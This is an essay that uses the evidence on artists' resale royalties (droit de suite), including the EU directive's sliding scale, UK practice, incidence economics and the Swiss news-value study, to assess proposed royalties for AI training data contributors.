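# Royalties for training data contributors, judged by the evidence on artists' resale rights

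## How resale royalties work and what a training data royalty would copy

A resale royalty is a small percentage of the price that goes to the artist, or to the artist's heirs, when someone resells an original work through the art trade. Lawyers also call it the resale right or, after the French law that began it, *droit de suite*. The artist has no say in whether the sale happens. About 90 countries have a resale royalty law.

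Several proposals would extend the idea of resale royalties to artificial intelligence by giving training data contributors part of what an AI model later earns. A training data contributor is a person or firm whose text, images, music or other work a developer used to train the model. Both payments are downstream royalties, because what an earlier contributor gets depends on revenue that someone else earns later. There is very little experience with training data royalties, so the century of practice with resale royalties can help predict how they would work, but only to the extent that the two arrangements are alike.

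### From Millet's *Angelus* to the Berne Convention

The French lawyer Albert Vaunois proposed the right in a newspaper article in 1893. His complaint, as Farchy and Graddy (2017), in *Les incidences économiques du droit de suite*, recount, was that painters and sculptors fared worse than musicians. The same complaint still carries most of the argument. Novelists and musicians go on earning from copies and performances, whereas a painter's income comes mainly from selling one object once, a contrast that WIPO's *The artist's resale right* puts at the centre of the case. (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for copyright and patents.)

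The campaign also used a caricature by Jean-Louis Forain, in which a boy in rags stands outside the auction house and tells his little sister that the painting inside is one of Papa's. The painting is *The Angelus* by Jean-François Millet, on sale for a million francs. Millet had sold it for 1,200, and his family was destitute. Farchy and Graddy tell this story as legend, and the prices are best treated as part of the legend. Ricketson (2015), in *Proposed international treaty on droit de suite/resale royalty right for visual artists*, treats such stories as appeals to sentiment. He supports the right but thinks parity with other kinds of author is the stronger argument for it.

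France's law of 20 May 1920 gave artists a percentage of the gross price at each public sale, starting at 1% for works between 1,000 and 10,000 francs and rising to 3% above 50,000. The law did not cover private sales, which left a large gap, but Ricketson points out that this also made collection far easier, since an authors' society could make agreements with the auction rooms. Belgium followed in 1921. Czechoslovakia (1926), Poland (1935) and Italy (1941) instead gave the artist a share of the increase in the work's value, so no royalty was due if the work had not gained value.

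The resale right entered the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, in 1948 and is now Article 14ter. The text, published by WIPO, grants artists an inalienable "interest in any sale of the work subsequent to the first transfer", but lets each country decide whether to adopt the right. Artists can claim royalties abroad only if their own country's law provides for the right, and only to the extent that the country of sale allows. National law sets the amounts and the method of collection. A British painter therefore gets nothing from a resale in New York, and an American painter generally gets nothing from one in London.

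### The European scale

By 2001, eleven European Union countries recognised the resale right but only seven collected the royalty, according to Farchy and Graddy. The European Union's *Directive 2001/84/EC* (2001) required every member state to have the right from 2006, on largely uniform terms. The directive covers resales that involve an auction house, gallery or dealer, but not sales between private individuals. States may also exempt a work that the seller bought directly from the artist less than three years earlier and resells for €10,000 or less, a concession to galleries that buy stock from artists. Artists cannot waive the right, even in advance, and it lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years. The seller owes the royalty unless the state makes the dealer or auction house liable. Each state sets the minimum resale price at which the royalty applies, which may not exceed €3,000.

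Each rate applies only to the part of the price within its band, like income tax brackets. The rates are 4% on the part up to €50,000, 3% from there to €200,000, 1% to €350,000, 0.5% to €500,000 and 0.25% on anything above. The royalty on any one sale is capped at €12,500.

| Sale price | Royalty | Royalty as share of price |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €2,000 | 4.0% |
| €120,000 | €4,100 | 3.4% |
| €200,000 | €6,500 | 3.3% |
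| €500,000 | €8,750 | 1.8% |
| €2,000,000 | €12,500 | 0.6% |
| €10,000,000 | €12,500 | 0.1% |

Take the sale at €120,000. The first €50,000 yields €2,000 and the remaining €70,000, at 3%, yields €2,100, which makes €4,100. For the ceiling, start from €500,000, where the four lower slices add up to €8,750. Another €3,750 fits under the cap, and at 0.25% it takes a further €1.5 million of price to produce it. The cap therefore starts to bind at €2 million. (States may charge 5% on the first slice, and in those that do it binds at €1.8 million.)

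A work that sells for €500,001 earns a royalty of €8,750, but some guides get this wrong. In a 2008 column on the Artquest site, the art-law writer Henry Lydiate gives the royalty as the full €12,500, the same as for a work that sells for €5 million.

Two features of the European scale matter for anyone thinking of copying it. First, its rates fall as the price rises, whereas the French rates of 1920 rose with the price. The drafters explained in the preamble that they wanted "to reduce the risk of sales relocating" to places without the royalty (market flight). Worry about New York and Geneva therefore shaped the rates before anyone had measured whether sales would move. Second, the drafters based the royalty on the sale price rather than the seller's gain, so a collector who paid €150,000 for a painting and sells it for €120,000 still owes €4,100. This fits poorly with the stated aim of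 letting artists share in the success of their work, but it means nobody has to establish what the seller paid.

### Britain, and the map in 2026

Britain had no resale right before the directive and did not want one. *The Artist's Resale Right Regulations 2006* (2006) introduced it on 14 February of that year, for living artists only. The directive allowed countries new to the right to delay payment to heirs until 2010, with up to two more years on request. Britain used all of that time, so heirs have qualified only since January 2012. Much of the later evidence comes from London because it was a major art market where the royalty was introduced on one known date and extended on another.

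The right survived Britain's departure from the EU. Its figures stayed in euros until 1 April 2024, the date the government's guidance page, *Artist's Resale Right*, gives for the switch to sterling. The numbers stayed the same, so €50,000 became £50,000, the €12,500 cap became £12,500, and the minimum price became £1,000. The art lawyer Jon Sharples, quoted in Shaw's *UK artist resale right at 20* (2026), says the cap has not gone up in 20 years and would be around £18,000 had it followed inflation. He is right in substance, although the switch raised the cap slightly because a pound is worth more than a euro. British artists cannot bill an auction house themselves. A collecting society, which collects royalties for many rightholders and pays them out after deducting its costs, does it for them.

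Counts of the countries that have the right differ. Ricketson found 81 in 2015, up from the 36 that the US Copyright Office had listed in 1992. Shaw puts the number at 90 in February 2026. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, counts more than 100 in its leaflet *A vital income for visual artists*. It adds that only a limited number have working systems, and lists Algeria, Brazil, India and Ivory Coast among the places that need proper enforcement. The number of countries where artists would notice the right's effects is probably closer to the lower counts, and may be smaller still.

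The United States, China and Japan have no resale right, and their absence matters more than the total number of countries that have one. Shaw reports that Chinese drafts from 2012 to 2014 included the right, but it was dropped, partly because the art trade objected. In the United States, courts struck down California's royalty, and Jerry Nadler, the congressman who has led the effort for a federal one, is retiring, as van Haaften-Schick (2026) reports in *Who Will Fight for Artists' Rights in Congress?*.

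In February 2026, Canada and South Korea were both working towards resale right laws in 2027. Canada's government had promised one in its 2025 budget but produced no legislation, then repeated the promise in November 2026, according to *Canada's proposed federal budget includes tax breaks for artists* (Ditmars, 2026). On 3 December, it announced amendments to the Copyright Act that would create the right, according to *Ottawa introduces resale right so visual artists earn* (NCR Now, 2026).

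### How a generative model earns money

A generative model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into text, an image or sound. Training sets these weights. For a text model, the developer gathers an enormous body of writing (web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives) and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program then works through the collection and, at each point, uses the weights to predict the next token from the ones before it. If the model assigned the actual next token a probability of p, the error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to one and large when p is small. The program processes trillions of tokens in batches, and after each batch it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

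Image models are trained differently. In one common method, the program adds random noise to captioned pictures and adjusts the model's weights until it can remove the noise. Whether a work is a novel or a photograph, it changes the weights only slightly, and every other work in the collection changes the same weights, so no separate part of the model belongs to it. Models do sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in training, but for most works nobody can isolate the author's contribution. Researchers can estimate it using methods called data attribution.

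Developers then train the model further on sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, which turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. They usually pay people by the hour or by the task for their part in this work. These workers are also training data contributors, but unlike most of the authors in the first stage, they have been paid.

Most leading developers keep a model's weights on servers and charge for its use instead of selling the model. Users pay by monthly subscription, and firms that build their own products on the model pay by the token. Some of the income comes from advertising, or from office software and search services that include a model in a single package price. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download and earn nothing directly.

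A model has no equivalent of an auction sale, in which one known painting is sold at one known price. The developer copies a contributor's work during training, before the model has earned anything. The money comes in later, in very many small payments, for outputs that mostly don't resemble any particular work.

### Base, rate and distribution rule

Every downstream royalty has to fix three quantities. The royalty base is the revenue or price on which the royalty is charged. The rate is the share of that base that goes to all contributors together, and base times rate gives the pool. The distribution rule divides the pool among individuals. If B is the base, r the rate and sᵢ the fraction that the rule assigns to contributor i, with all the fractions adding up to one, then before collection costs

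payment to contributor i = B × r × sᵢ

For a resale, B is the price net of tax and r comes from the scale. The fraction sᵢ is almost always one, because most works have a single artist. The royalty on the €120,000 painting is therefore 120,000 × 3.42% × 1, or about €4,100. Where several heirs share a royalty, inheritance law has already set their shares.

For a model, the base, the rate and the division among contributors are all undecided, and the division is the new question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service takes in €1 billion a year and owes 1% of it in royalties, or €10 million. If five million contributors share that equally, each gets €2. If one news archive gets a tenth of it instead, the archive receives €1 million and everyone else about €1.80. Agreeing on the base and the rate wouldn't settle which division is right. Europe's taper and cap don't transfer in any obvious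 way either, because they apply to the price of a single work, and a model's revenue doesn't come from selling single works. Capping the service's entire €10 million bill at €12,500 would be absurd. A cap on what each contributor receives might make sense, but it would be a different rule with a different purpose.

### Where the comparison holds

Painters and training data contributors face a similar problem of timing. An unknown painter sells cheaply because nobody can tell what the work will be worth, and a later owner collects the gain. People who posted essays, photographs or code ten years ago could not have known that a model would one day earn money from them, and those who licensed archives early may have had only a rough idea. The comparison fits best for contributors who agreed to be paid, such as early licensors or annotators on an hourly rate. Many others never received a first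 payment from the developer. Their grievance may be stronger than the painter's, but it is partly about that missing payment, and a share of later revenue is only one way to make up for it.

Both schemes also give a right to payment without a veto. Farchy and Graddy explain that once a collector has bought a work, the artist can neither authorise nor forbid its use, so the law gives the artist a right to remuneration. A training data royalty in its usual form would likewise let the developer train and oblige it to pay. The comparison makes the training royalty look somewhat better than it is, because the resale right took nothing from painters, who had already sold their work. Authors may hold a right under copyright to refuse training (countries differ on this), and they would lose it if a royalty replaced it.

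The resale right is also less purely an author's right than its supporters suggest. Max-EuP 2012's *Artist's Resale Right (Droit de Suite)*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law, notes that some compare it to a levy, and that Norway and Iceland until recently treated it as one in their statutes. A levy is a charge that the law sets on a product or service and that is paid into a pool for rightholders, without individual licences. Many schemes for AI would closely resemble a levy.

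### Where it is weak

The resale directive covers physical works that the artist made personally and limited editions that are normally signed or numbered. At an auction, the catalogue lists the author and title, and the winning bid sets the price. For three years after a sale, artists or their representatives can demand from the dealer any information they need to secure payment. A training collection holds millions of works. Many are anonymous, duplicated or quoted in other works in the collection, and none has a price. The administrators of a training data royalty would have to create the kind of records that the art trade already keeps for its own purposes.

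A resale scheme has one claimant and a fixed percentage, so nobody has to work out how much of the €120,000 resulted from the painter's work, the dealer's promotion or a rising market. A training data royalty would divide one pool among millions of claimants, so its distribution rule would have to either measure each claimant's contribution or use a substitute such as equal shares or word counts.

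A training data royalty would also go to different people. Resale royalties go to people who make originals, whereas developers train mainly on text and digital images. The directive excludes writers' and composers' manuscripts, which the Berne article includes, and an illustrator who works only on screen may have nothing to resell. CISAC connects the resale right with AI, complaining that developers train on millions of protected artworks, often without permission or payment. But it presents the right as a continuing income for artists under that pressure, not as a template for charging developers.

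The companies that owe a training data royalty should be easier to find than those that owe a resale royalty, because a handful of them earn most of the revenue from leading models. By Lydiate's account, the British collecting society DACS had to contact more than 5,000 dealers and auctioneers in its first two years of collecting the resale royalty. Finding the people to be paid would not be easy, particularly if countries kept the Berne rule of reciprocity, because a developer would need to know the nationality of whoever wrote each web page, while an auction house can look up a painter's.

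## What triggers payment and which revenue is counted

The price on which a resale royalty is calculated is easy to establish, because royalties are due only on sales that involve a member of the art trade, and the auction house or dealer can take the price from its own invoice. The European Union's directive exempts even private owners' sales to non-profit public museums.

Even so, many art sales are private, and the trade neither reports nor publishes their prices. The US Copyright Office's *Resale Royalties* (2013) put these deals at 60% of art sales. A 2011 federal bill would have avoided this problem by charging 7% only on auction sales of $10,000 or more, at houses selling over $25 million of visual art a year, and by excluding internet sales. The revenue base is easy to measure partly because lawmakers choose to cover only sales whose prices they can see.

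At an auction, the sale both entitles the artist to a royalty and produces the money to pay it. With an AI model, the copying happens well before there is any revenue, and Farchy and Blain (2025), in *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, warn that proving a work was copied does not establish how much is owed. They compare a list of training sources to a list of what is in a cook's cupboards, which doesn't show how much of each ingredient went into a dish. They wrote their economics report for the CSPLA, the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, and much of it concerns which AI revenue payments should be based on.

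### Price or gain

California's former royalty statute, published by FindLaw, required the seller to pay 5% of the whole resale price, provided that the price was at least $1,000 and no lower than what the seller had paid. The size of the royalty did not depend on the seller's gain. People often describe it incorrectly as a charge on that gain, and *Study on the Artist's Resale Right*, a set of slides by Farchy and Graddy for WIPO, contrasts Europe's "resale price" with California's "profit". Czechoslovakia, Poland and Italy did have laws that based the royalty on the seller's gain.

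The table compares the three rules for a painting that the seller bought for €100,000. The 20% rate on gains is hypothetical, and the 5% rate is California's.

| Rule | Sold at €80,000 | Sold at €104,000 | Sold at €200,000 | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the price | €4,000 | €5,200 | €10,000 | The sale price |
| 5% of the price, unless the seller makes a loss | €0 | €5,200 | €10,000 | The sale price, and whether the seller paid more |
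| 20% of the gain | €0 | €800 | €20,000 | The sale price and the exact purchase price |

At €104,000 the seller has gained €4,000 but owes €5,200 under California's rule. A column from The Art Newspaper, reposted as *california and droit de suite* (2014), gives the example of a work bought for $950 and resold for $1,000, on which the $50 royalty equals the entire profit. Since the seller keeps 95% of the price, the royalty wipes out any gain below about 5.3%. The rule could also make a price just below the purchase price better for the seller than one slightly above it. The seller in the table would keep all of €99,999, because no royalty would be due, but only €99,750 of €105,000.

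A charge on the seller's gain would avoid these results, but it depends on the purchase price, which often only the seller knows. The purchase may have been private and decades ago, and an heir may have paid nothing. Someone would also have to decide whether restoration, insurance and inflation count as costs, and the seller would save money by overstating them. The directive's drafters chose to base the royalty on the sale price, citing the experience of countries that already had the right.

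For an AI developer, the equivalent of the gain is profit, which is at least as hard to measure. Accountants can spread the cost of chips over more or fewer years. A company that owns both a cloud business and a model can choose what one charges the other for computing. A developer that spends all its income on the next model may show no profit for years while its revenue multiplies. Johann, Drazilova and colleagues (2023) observe in *The value of journalistic content for the Google search engine in Switzerland* that online advertising has settled on sharing revenue instead of profit, and they suggest that transparency and practicality may be the reasons.

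Revenue is therefore the better base for a training data royalty, but it has the problem illustrated by the $950 painting. A 5% royalty on revenue takes all the profit of a company with a 5% margin, and a company losing money still has to pay. A low rate makes this problem tolerable but doesn't remove it.

### Thresholds and caps

The directive allows a minimum sale price of up to €3,000, to keep collection costs in proportion to what the artist receives. A 4% royalty on €3,000 is €120, and on Britain's minimum of £1,000 it is £40. Once a sale reaches the minimum, the royalty applies to the whole price, so where the minimum is €3,000, no royalty is due on a work sold for €2,999.

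A cap limits the royalty on high-priced sales. Under Europe's cap, the royalty is the same on a €10 million painting as on a €2 million one, so the owner of the more expensive painting saves no more by selling it in New York.

Neither a threshold nor a cap would work for AI if applied to each sale. Chatbot subscriptions cost about $20 a month, so a minimum of €1,000 per transaction would exempt practically all of them. A threshold would have to apply to a company's yearly revenue, and its drafters would have to decide whether a company that crosses it owes royalties on all its revenue or only on the part above the threshold. Suppose the rate is 1% and the threshold is €10 million. If the royalty covers all revenue, a company that grows from €9.9 million to €10.1 million would go from owing nothing to owing €101,000, which gives it a reason to split in two. If the royalty covers only the part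 above the threshold, the company would owe €1,000. A cap on each company's total royalties would favour the largest developers, because they would owe nothing on further sales after reaching it, while smaller rivals would keep paying.

### Which revenue to charge

Spending on training is the base closest to the copying. The developer knows the amount before it has any customers, and nobody has to trace income. But the payment would depend on how much the training cost rather than how well the model sold, so it would not be a downstream royalty. It would also reward developers for training cheaply, for example by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Two companies could earn the same revenue from the same contributors' work, and the one that distilled would owe far less.

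Farchy and Blain reject this base for a broader reason. They argue that developing a model creates no value until a company deploys it in a product and charges for it. They would therefore move the charge from development to deployment, and extend it beyond the few large developers to the companies that build products on other people's models. Their economic claim is too strong, since a trained model is an asset before anyone sells access to it, but their advice on where to collect the money is sound.

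Developers earn several kinds of revenue from deploying a model, and a royalty on only one kind would treat competitors very differently. Subscriptions are the simplest to count because the price and the payer are known. Developers also sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. According to estimates for 2024 cited by Farchy and Blain, subscriptions brought in about 73% of OpenAI's revenue but only about 15% of Anthropic's. Most of the rest of Anthropic's revenue came through APIs. The mix has probably changed since, but a royalty on subscriptions alone would have taken almost five times as large a share of OpenAI's revenue as of Anthropic's.

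Advertising revenue is harder to attribute, because advertisers pay for attention and not for any work. Copyright practice offers a partial answer. Television channels funded by advertising negotiate deductions from the royalty base with rightholders, and cinema royalties exclude confectionery sales. A search engine that shows advertisements beside an AI-written answer would need a similar deduction for searches in which the answer played no part.

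A royalty on revenue can count API sales twice. Suppose a legal-software company pays a developer €40 million a year for API access and bills law firms €100 million. If everyone owes 1% of revenue, the developer pays €400,000 and the software company €1 million, so contributors collect €1.4 million. A rival that trained its own model and billed the same amount would owe only €1 million. Value added tax avoids this by letting each company deduct what it paid its suppliers. Under the same rule, the software company would owe 1% of €60 million and the developer 1% of €40 million, for a total of €1 million. Charging only the final sale would raise the same sum from fewer payers. Farchy and Blain ask the French finance ministry to map the chain so that nobody counts revenue twice, but they do not choose between these methods.

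A resale royalty is generally due on the full price each time a work is resold, even if one was paid on an earlier resale. California exempted resales by dealers for ten years after the artist first sold the work to a dealer, as long as only dealers had owned it in between.

The revenue from an AI product is harder to identify when it is sold as part of a bundle. Farchy and Blain give the example of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which existing Windows customers can buy as an add-on. The royalty base is then the extra amount they pay. If Microsoft instead included the assistant in a standard package and raised the price from €10 to €13 a month (invented figures), €3 would be a reasonable base for as long as the old package stayed on sale. After that, there would be no price without the assistant to compare against.

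A free service has no revenue to take a percentage of. Farchy and Blain argue that a company which chooses not to charge for something cannot then claim that the base is zero. This is reasonable, because otherwise a phone maker could give away a chatbot to sell phones and owe nothing. But a percentage still has to be applied to some amount. French law allows a lump sum where nobody can establish the base in practice, and the provider of a free chatbot might owe a fixed amount per active user, which would be closer to a levy than to a royalty.

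Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may produce revenue for other companies but not for their developer. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, and Amazon sold access to it through its Bedrock cloud service. A royalty on deployment revenue would apply to Amazon's income from those sales. It would not cover a hospital that runs the same model on its own computers, because the hospital doesn't sell access to it. Nor would it cover a developer that keeps its best model for its own engineers.

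The most workable royalty base is probably what final customers pay for AI services, with negotiated deductions for bundles and advertising. This base would exclude in-house use, much as the resale right excludes private sales, although in-house use of AI may be a much larger gap.

### Payment by purpose

Farchy and Blain propose three royalty rates to apply to this base, depending on what the AI product is for. Companies would pay least for general models, in which any one catalogue is replaceable, such as a model trained on novels and used to answer an insurance company's clients. They would pay more for specialised tools that need particular works but do not compete with them, such as an application that names a song as it plays. They would pay most for tools whose output can replace the contributors' own work, such as an image generator that imitates illustrators' styles. SACEM, the French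 music collecting society, already works on this principle and charges a hairdresser with background music a much lower percentage than a nightclub. Farchy and Blain give no percentages. Rightholders would propose them and renegotiate the licences every year, for instance in a voluntary marketplace.

However, one product can belong to all three levels. A general chatbot that answers the insurance question will also write a story on request, and often illustrate it. The services with the most revenue could then claim the lowest rate. Farchy and Blain borrow the idea of intended purpose from the EU's AI Act, which defines it by what the provider states in its manuals, advertising and technical documents. Companies would therefore have some influence over their own classification. Regulators could sample actual requests instead, but they would need to divide each subscription's revenue among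 several rates.

Another option is to price data by the stage at which the developer uses it, but Farchy and Blain reject this because outsiders usually cannot see which stage that is. Stage pricing has some logic, since removing one collection from the first, enormous round of training hardly changes a model, whereas a relevant collection can be crucial in fine-tuning (further training for a special task) or in retrieval, where the system looks up documents while it composes an answer. But a company could buy an archive at the low price for first-round training and then use it for fine-tuning, which should cost much more. Farchy and Blain make an exception for data that carries a systematic hidden mark.

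Their objection is convincing for training but weaker for retrieval, which often leaves visible traces such as citations. fög (2025), a media research centre at the University of Zurich, asked ChatGPT and Perplexity 1,176 questions about current events and found that 73.2% of the sources ChatGPT cited were journalistic media. Citations do not show how much each source contributed, but outsiders can count them. A separate price for retrieval therefore looks enforceable, unlike separate prices for two kinds of training.

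### From a billion francs to 154 million

Farchy and Blain use the Swiss study of Google search by Johann and colleagues as an example of how one might calculate a rate. The consultancy FehrAdvice carried out the study in 2023 for the Swiss publishers' association, which wanted Google to pay for using news. The calculation has four steps.

1. Advertisers spent about CHF 1.1 billion a year on search advertising in Switzerland. Google's 90.8% share of searches makes its part roughly CHF 1 billion.
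2. About 55% of searches look for information, as opposed to a product or a particular website. That leaves CHF 549 million.
3. In an online experiment with 1,573 people, 70% said they wanted a Google that included media content. Johann and colleagues treat 70% of the remaining revenue, CHF 385 million, as depending on the media.
4. They set the publishers' fair share at 40%, which gives CHF 154 million a year.

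Farchy and Blain print CHF 345 million for the third step, evidently a misprint for 385 million. Forty per cent of 345 million is 138 million, but they report 154 million, which is 40 per cent of 385 million.

The multiplication is correct, but each percentage is disputable. Johann and colleagues apply the 55%, which is a share of searches, to revenue, although a search for a hotel probably brings in more advertising money than a search for a fact. The 55% also covers far more than news, since their own example of an information search is someone looking for a recipe.

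The 70% matters most, but it measures a stated preference, not how many people would leave. The same experiment also included a measure closer to behaviour. Half the participants saw search results without any media content, and FehrAdvice & Partners' *Study on ancillary copyright and related rights* (2023), a two-page summary, reports that they were only 8% less likely to choose Google for their next search. Replacing 70% with 8% reduces the payment to about CHF 18 million.

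The 40% is based on AdSense, the service through which Google places advertisements on other companies' websites. Google passes on between 51% and 68% of the advertising revenue to those websites and keeps the rest. Johann and colleagues give publishers roughly the share that Google keeps, because they argue that a search engine contributes more by bringing many sources together. They also note that Microsoft gives publishers 60% on its own news pages. *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) uses a bargaining model for the United States and arrives at 50%.

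| Assumption changed | Annual payment (CHF million) |
|---|---|
| None | 154 |
| 80% of searches look for information, another estimate that Johann and colleagues cite | 224 |
| Publishers receive 60% | 231 |
| Publishers receive 50% | 192 |
| 8% of the revenue depends on media content | 18 |
| None of the revenue depends on media content | 0 |

The last row gives Google's position. Liu (2025), in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*, describes a randomised trial in which Google removed European press results for 1% of users in eight EU countries for two and a half months. Daily users fell by 0.8% and search advertising revenue did not change. Google ran the trial while negotiating with publishers, though a later update to Liu's *Our experiment on the value of European news content* reports that the firm Coalfire confirmed the set-up and calculations. Critics quoted by Press Gazette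 objected that the trial ignored the value of user data, and that people who did not find the news in search may have looked for it on Google News.

The trial is better evidence than a stated preference because it recorded what people did and what Google earned. But it was a short test of a small change. People might keep using Google out of habit during a few weeks without news, but break that habit if it lost the press permanently. A survey-based figure can also come out low. Project DISCO, a technology-industry policy site, took the extra half franc a month that participants in the Swiss study would pay for a Google with media content, applied the same 40%, and got about $24 million a year.

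### Why rates come from bargaining

Farchy and Blain accept that the Swiss percentages are disputable, and they find no formula behind the rates in older industries either. Custom and bargaining power produced both the share that French book authors receive, on average about 10% of bookshop revenue, and the share that Spotify keeps, about 30% of its revenue, before passing on the rest.

A simple bargaining model shows why the value of the content does not determine the price. Each side compares a deal with what it would have without one, and the two split the joint gain equally. Suppose a search engine earns 100 with a publisher's articles and 92 without them, while the publisher earns 10 with the readers the search engine sends and 4 without them. A deal is worth 8 to the search engine and 6 to the publisher, or 14 together. To leave each side 7 better off, the search engine pays the publisher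 1, even though the articles are worth 8 to it. Now suppose a chatbot answers the question and sends no readers. The publisher gains only the payment, so the joint gain is 8 and the payment rises to 4.

Contributors to a training collection get no readers in return, which should push the price up. But a single contributor has little bargaining power, because the developer can usually do without any one catalogue. Farchy and Blain expect that once OpenAI has signed a well-known newspaper in each European country, it will have little reason to sign another. Thousands of publishers that refuse together are much harder to replace, so the rate depends heavily on whether contributors bargain alone or as a group.

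Legislators can impose a rate instead, but the bargaining then takes place in parliament. The EU directive's preamble presents its scale of rates as a way of "reconciling the various interests involved" in the art market, and gives no calculation for the 4% or any of the lower rates.

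## Who bears the royalty and what it does to prices

The person legally required to pay a royalty can often pass the cost on to others. Economists use the term incidence for who ends up bearing the cost. Critics of the resale right argue that much of its incidence falls on artists, because buyers pay them less for new work.

At an auction, it matters little whether the seller or the buyer is charged the royalty. Suppose a collector will spend at most €10,400 on a painting, ignoring the auction house's fees. Without a royalty, the collector can bid the full amount. If the house adds a 4% royalty to the buyer's bill, the collector can bid only €10,000, and the seller loses €400, about as much as if the seller had paid the royalty. In the doctoral thesis *Artist's Resale Right and the Art Market*, Chavale (2024) reports that British auction houses and most galleries charge the buyer, and concludes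 that the critics' argument fails in Britain. That doesn't follow, because anyone who buys a painting today may later have to sell it to bidders who also bid less because of the royalty.

The split depends on which side can more easily walk away. In the textbook formula, buyers bear a share of a small charge equal to

Eₛ ÷ (Eₛ + E_d)

where Eₛ is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1%, and E_d is the percentage by which buyers then buy less. If the owner of an old painting has to sell it, Eₛ is close to zero and the owner bears nearly the whole charge.

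### From a later royalty to a lower first price

The case that artists pay for their own royalty rests on three premises:

1. People who buy new art know that a royalty will be due if they resell it.
2. The price they will pay depends partly on what they expect from a resale.
3. They compete with one another, so artists already receive roughly what their work is worth to buyers.

If all three hold, buyers will take the expected royalty off the price they pay the artist. *The Unconvincing Case for Resale Royalties* (Rub, 2014) makes this argument, and ArtsJournal's *Droit de suite revisited* (2014) illustrates it with a house worth $250,000. Nobody would still pay that much if a new law gave the present owner a share of any profit the next owner made.

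The size of the fall is

fall in first price = chance of resale × rate × resale price ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Money due in ten years is worth less than money today, so a future royalty has to be discounted. Suppose a painting sells for €5,000 and has a 20% chance of being resold for €20,000 in ten years. At a rate of 4%, the royalty would be €800, and a 20% chance of owing €800 is worth €160 before discounting. Discounting at 7% a year divides that by 1.97, which leaves about €81, or 1.6% of the first price.

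| Assumption changed | Fall in first price | Share of €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | €81 | 1.6% |
| 3% chance of resale | €12 | 0.2% |
| Certain resale | €407 | 8.1% |
| Resale at €5,000 | €20 | 0.4% |

The 3% is a low estimate of the share of artists whose work ever reaches the resale market. The law firm Patterson Belknap Webb & Tyler cited it when opposing a resale right in the United States. The predicted loss is therefore tiny for most artists.

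Chavale interviewed auction specialists, gallerists and dealers, who said that some private buyers first hear of the royalty after the sale, and that galleries often absorb it rather than argue. They thought it mattered more to trade buyers than to private ones, and most at prices around £10,000. Buyers who intend to keep a painting for life have little reason to think about resale.

The assumption that buyers compete is more important. Karp and Perloff (1992), in *Legal Requirements that Artists Receive Resale Royalties*, consider a dealer so powerful that artists already get the lowest price they will accept. Such a dealer can't lower the price further, so the royalty comes out of the dealer's profit and the artist gains. Karp and Perloff doubt that many dealers have this power, and Rub points out that the United States has more than 6,000 galleries and dealers, with the largest fifty taking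 only about 40% of revenue. This is good evidence of competition in the market as a whole, but weaker evidence of competition for the work of an unknown painter, who may have an offer from just one gallery.

### Why an even exchange can hurt the artist

In the worked example, the artist gives up €81 today for a claim that the buyer values at €81. The claim is probably worth less to the artist because it has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying €800 in ten years. Karp and Perloff observe that a collector who owns works by many artists can spread this risk, whereas an artist's royalties all depend on one career.

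A poor artist also needs the money sooner. If the artist discounts future income at 15% a year instead of 7%, perhaps because borrowing is expensive, the claim is worth only about €40. Ginsburgh (2005) argues in *The economic consequences of droit de suite in the European Union* that the harm is greatest for artists early in their careers, who value the lost income most and whose work has yet to reach the resale market. Karp and Perloff add that some may take other jobs before they have time to improve.

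Chris Sprigman and Guy Rub put the objection more strongly in an article quoted by The Art Law Blog (2018): "99% of artists will likely lose, so that the top 1% can win." The size of the loss matters as well as the number of losers. Buyers have no reason to pay an artist less if they can tell that the work will never be resold. If they can't tell, every young artist has to give up something like €81, and a few later collect much more.

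Karp and Perloff worry most about promotion. A dealer who buys a painting pays the whole cost of advertising the artist, but with a 4% royalty keeps only 96% of any increase in the resale price, so spending €100 to raise that price by €103 would lose money. But in their model, artists who can choose both the first price and the royalty rate generally want some royalty, and in a version where making the work costs nothing, they rely on the royalty alone. Karp and Perloff object to a government fixing one rate for everybody. Their model leaves out risk, which is the main reason to prefer cash up front.

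Solow (1998), in *An Economic Analysis of the Droit de Suite*, argues that a resale royalty can raise the price of a work's first sale. Once artists have sold their early works, they can profit by producing many similar ones, even if this makes the early ones less valuable. Buyers who foresee this pay less. A royalty gives artists a stake in their early works, so buyers have more reason to believe the artists will protect the value of those works.

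The logic is sound, but at European rates the royalty gives artists only a small stake in the value of their earlier works. Suppose ten early works are worth €10,000 each, and selling many new ones would reduce their value by a fifth. The owners would lose €20,000 in total. The artist would lose 4% of that in royalties, or €800, and only if all ten were resold. Most artists have a far larger stake in the price of their next painting.

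### The ban on waiving the royalty

European artists cannot waive the resale right, so an artist who would prefer the €81 now isn't allowed to take it. Bolch, Damon and Hinshaw (1988), in *Visual Artists Rights Act 1987*, complained that such laws treat artists, like children, as unfit to dispose of their own property.

Waivers are banned because buyers could otherwise demand one with every purchase. Rub describes how this happened in American publishing, where the Copyright Act of 1909 let authors recover their rights after 28 years, but publishers routinely made them sign those future rights away in advance. In 1976, Congress made the equivalent right impossible to give up. Rub found a similar loophole in a 2014 bill for a federal resale royalty. The bill would have given the money to whoever owned the copyright, so a collector could have asked for the copyright along with the painting.

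Artists can also write a royalty into a private contract. In 1971, the dealer Seth Siegelaub and the lawyer Robert Projansky published a model contract that gave the artist 15% of any increase in value, but few artists used it. Karp and Perloff suggest that either artists don't want royalties or such contracts cost too much to enforce against later owners. If enforcement is the problem, a public register of artists and sales, which Karp and Perloff favour, could help artists who want a royalty without imposing one on those who don't.

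A ban on waiving the royalty helps artists mainly when one buyer dictates terms, because they would otherwise get nothing for giving it up. When many buyers compete, an artist who waives the royalty gets a higher price in return, so a ban takes away a useful option.

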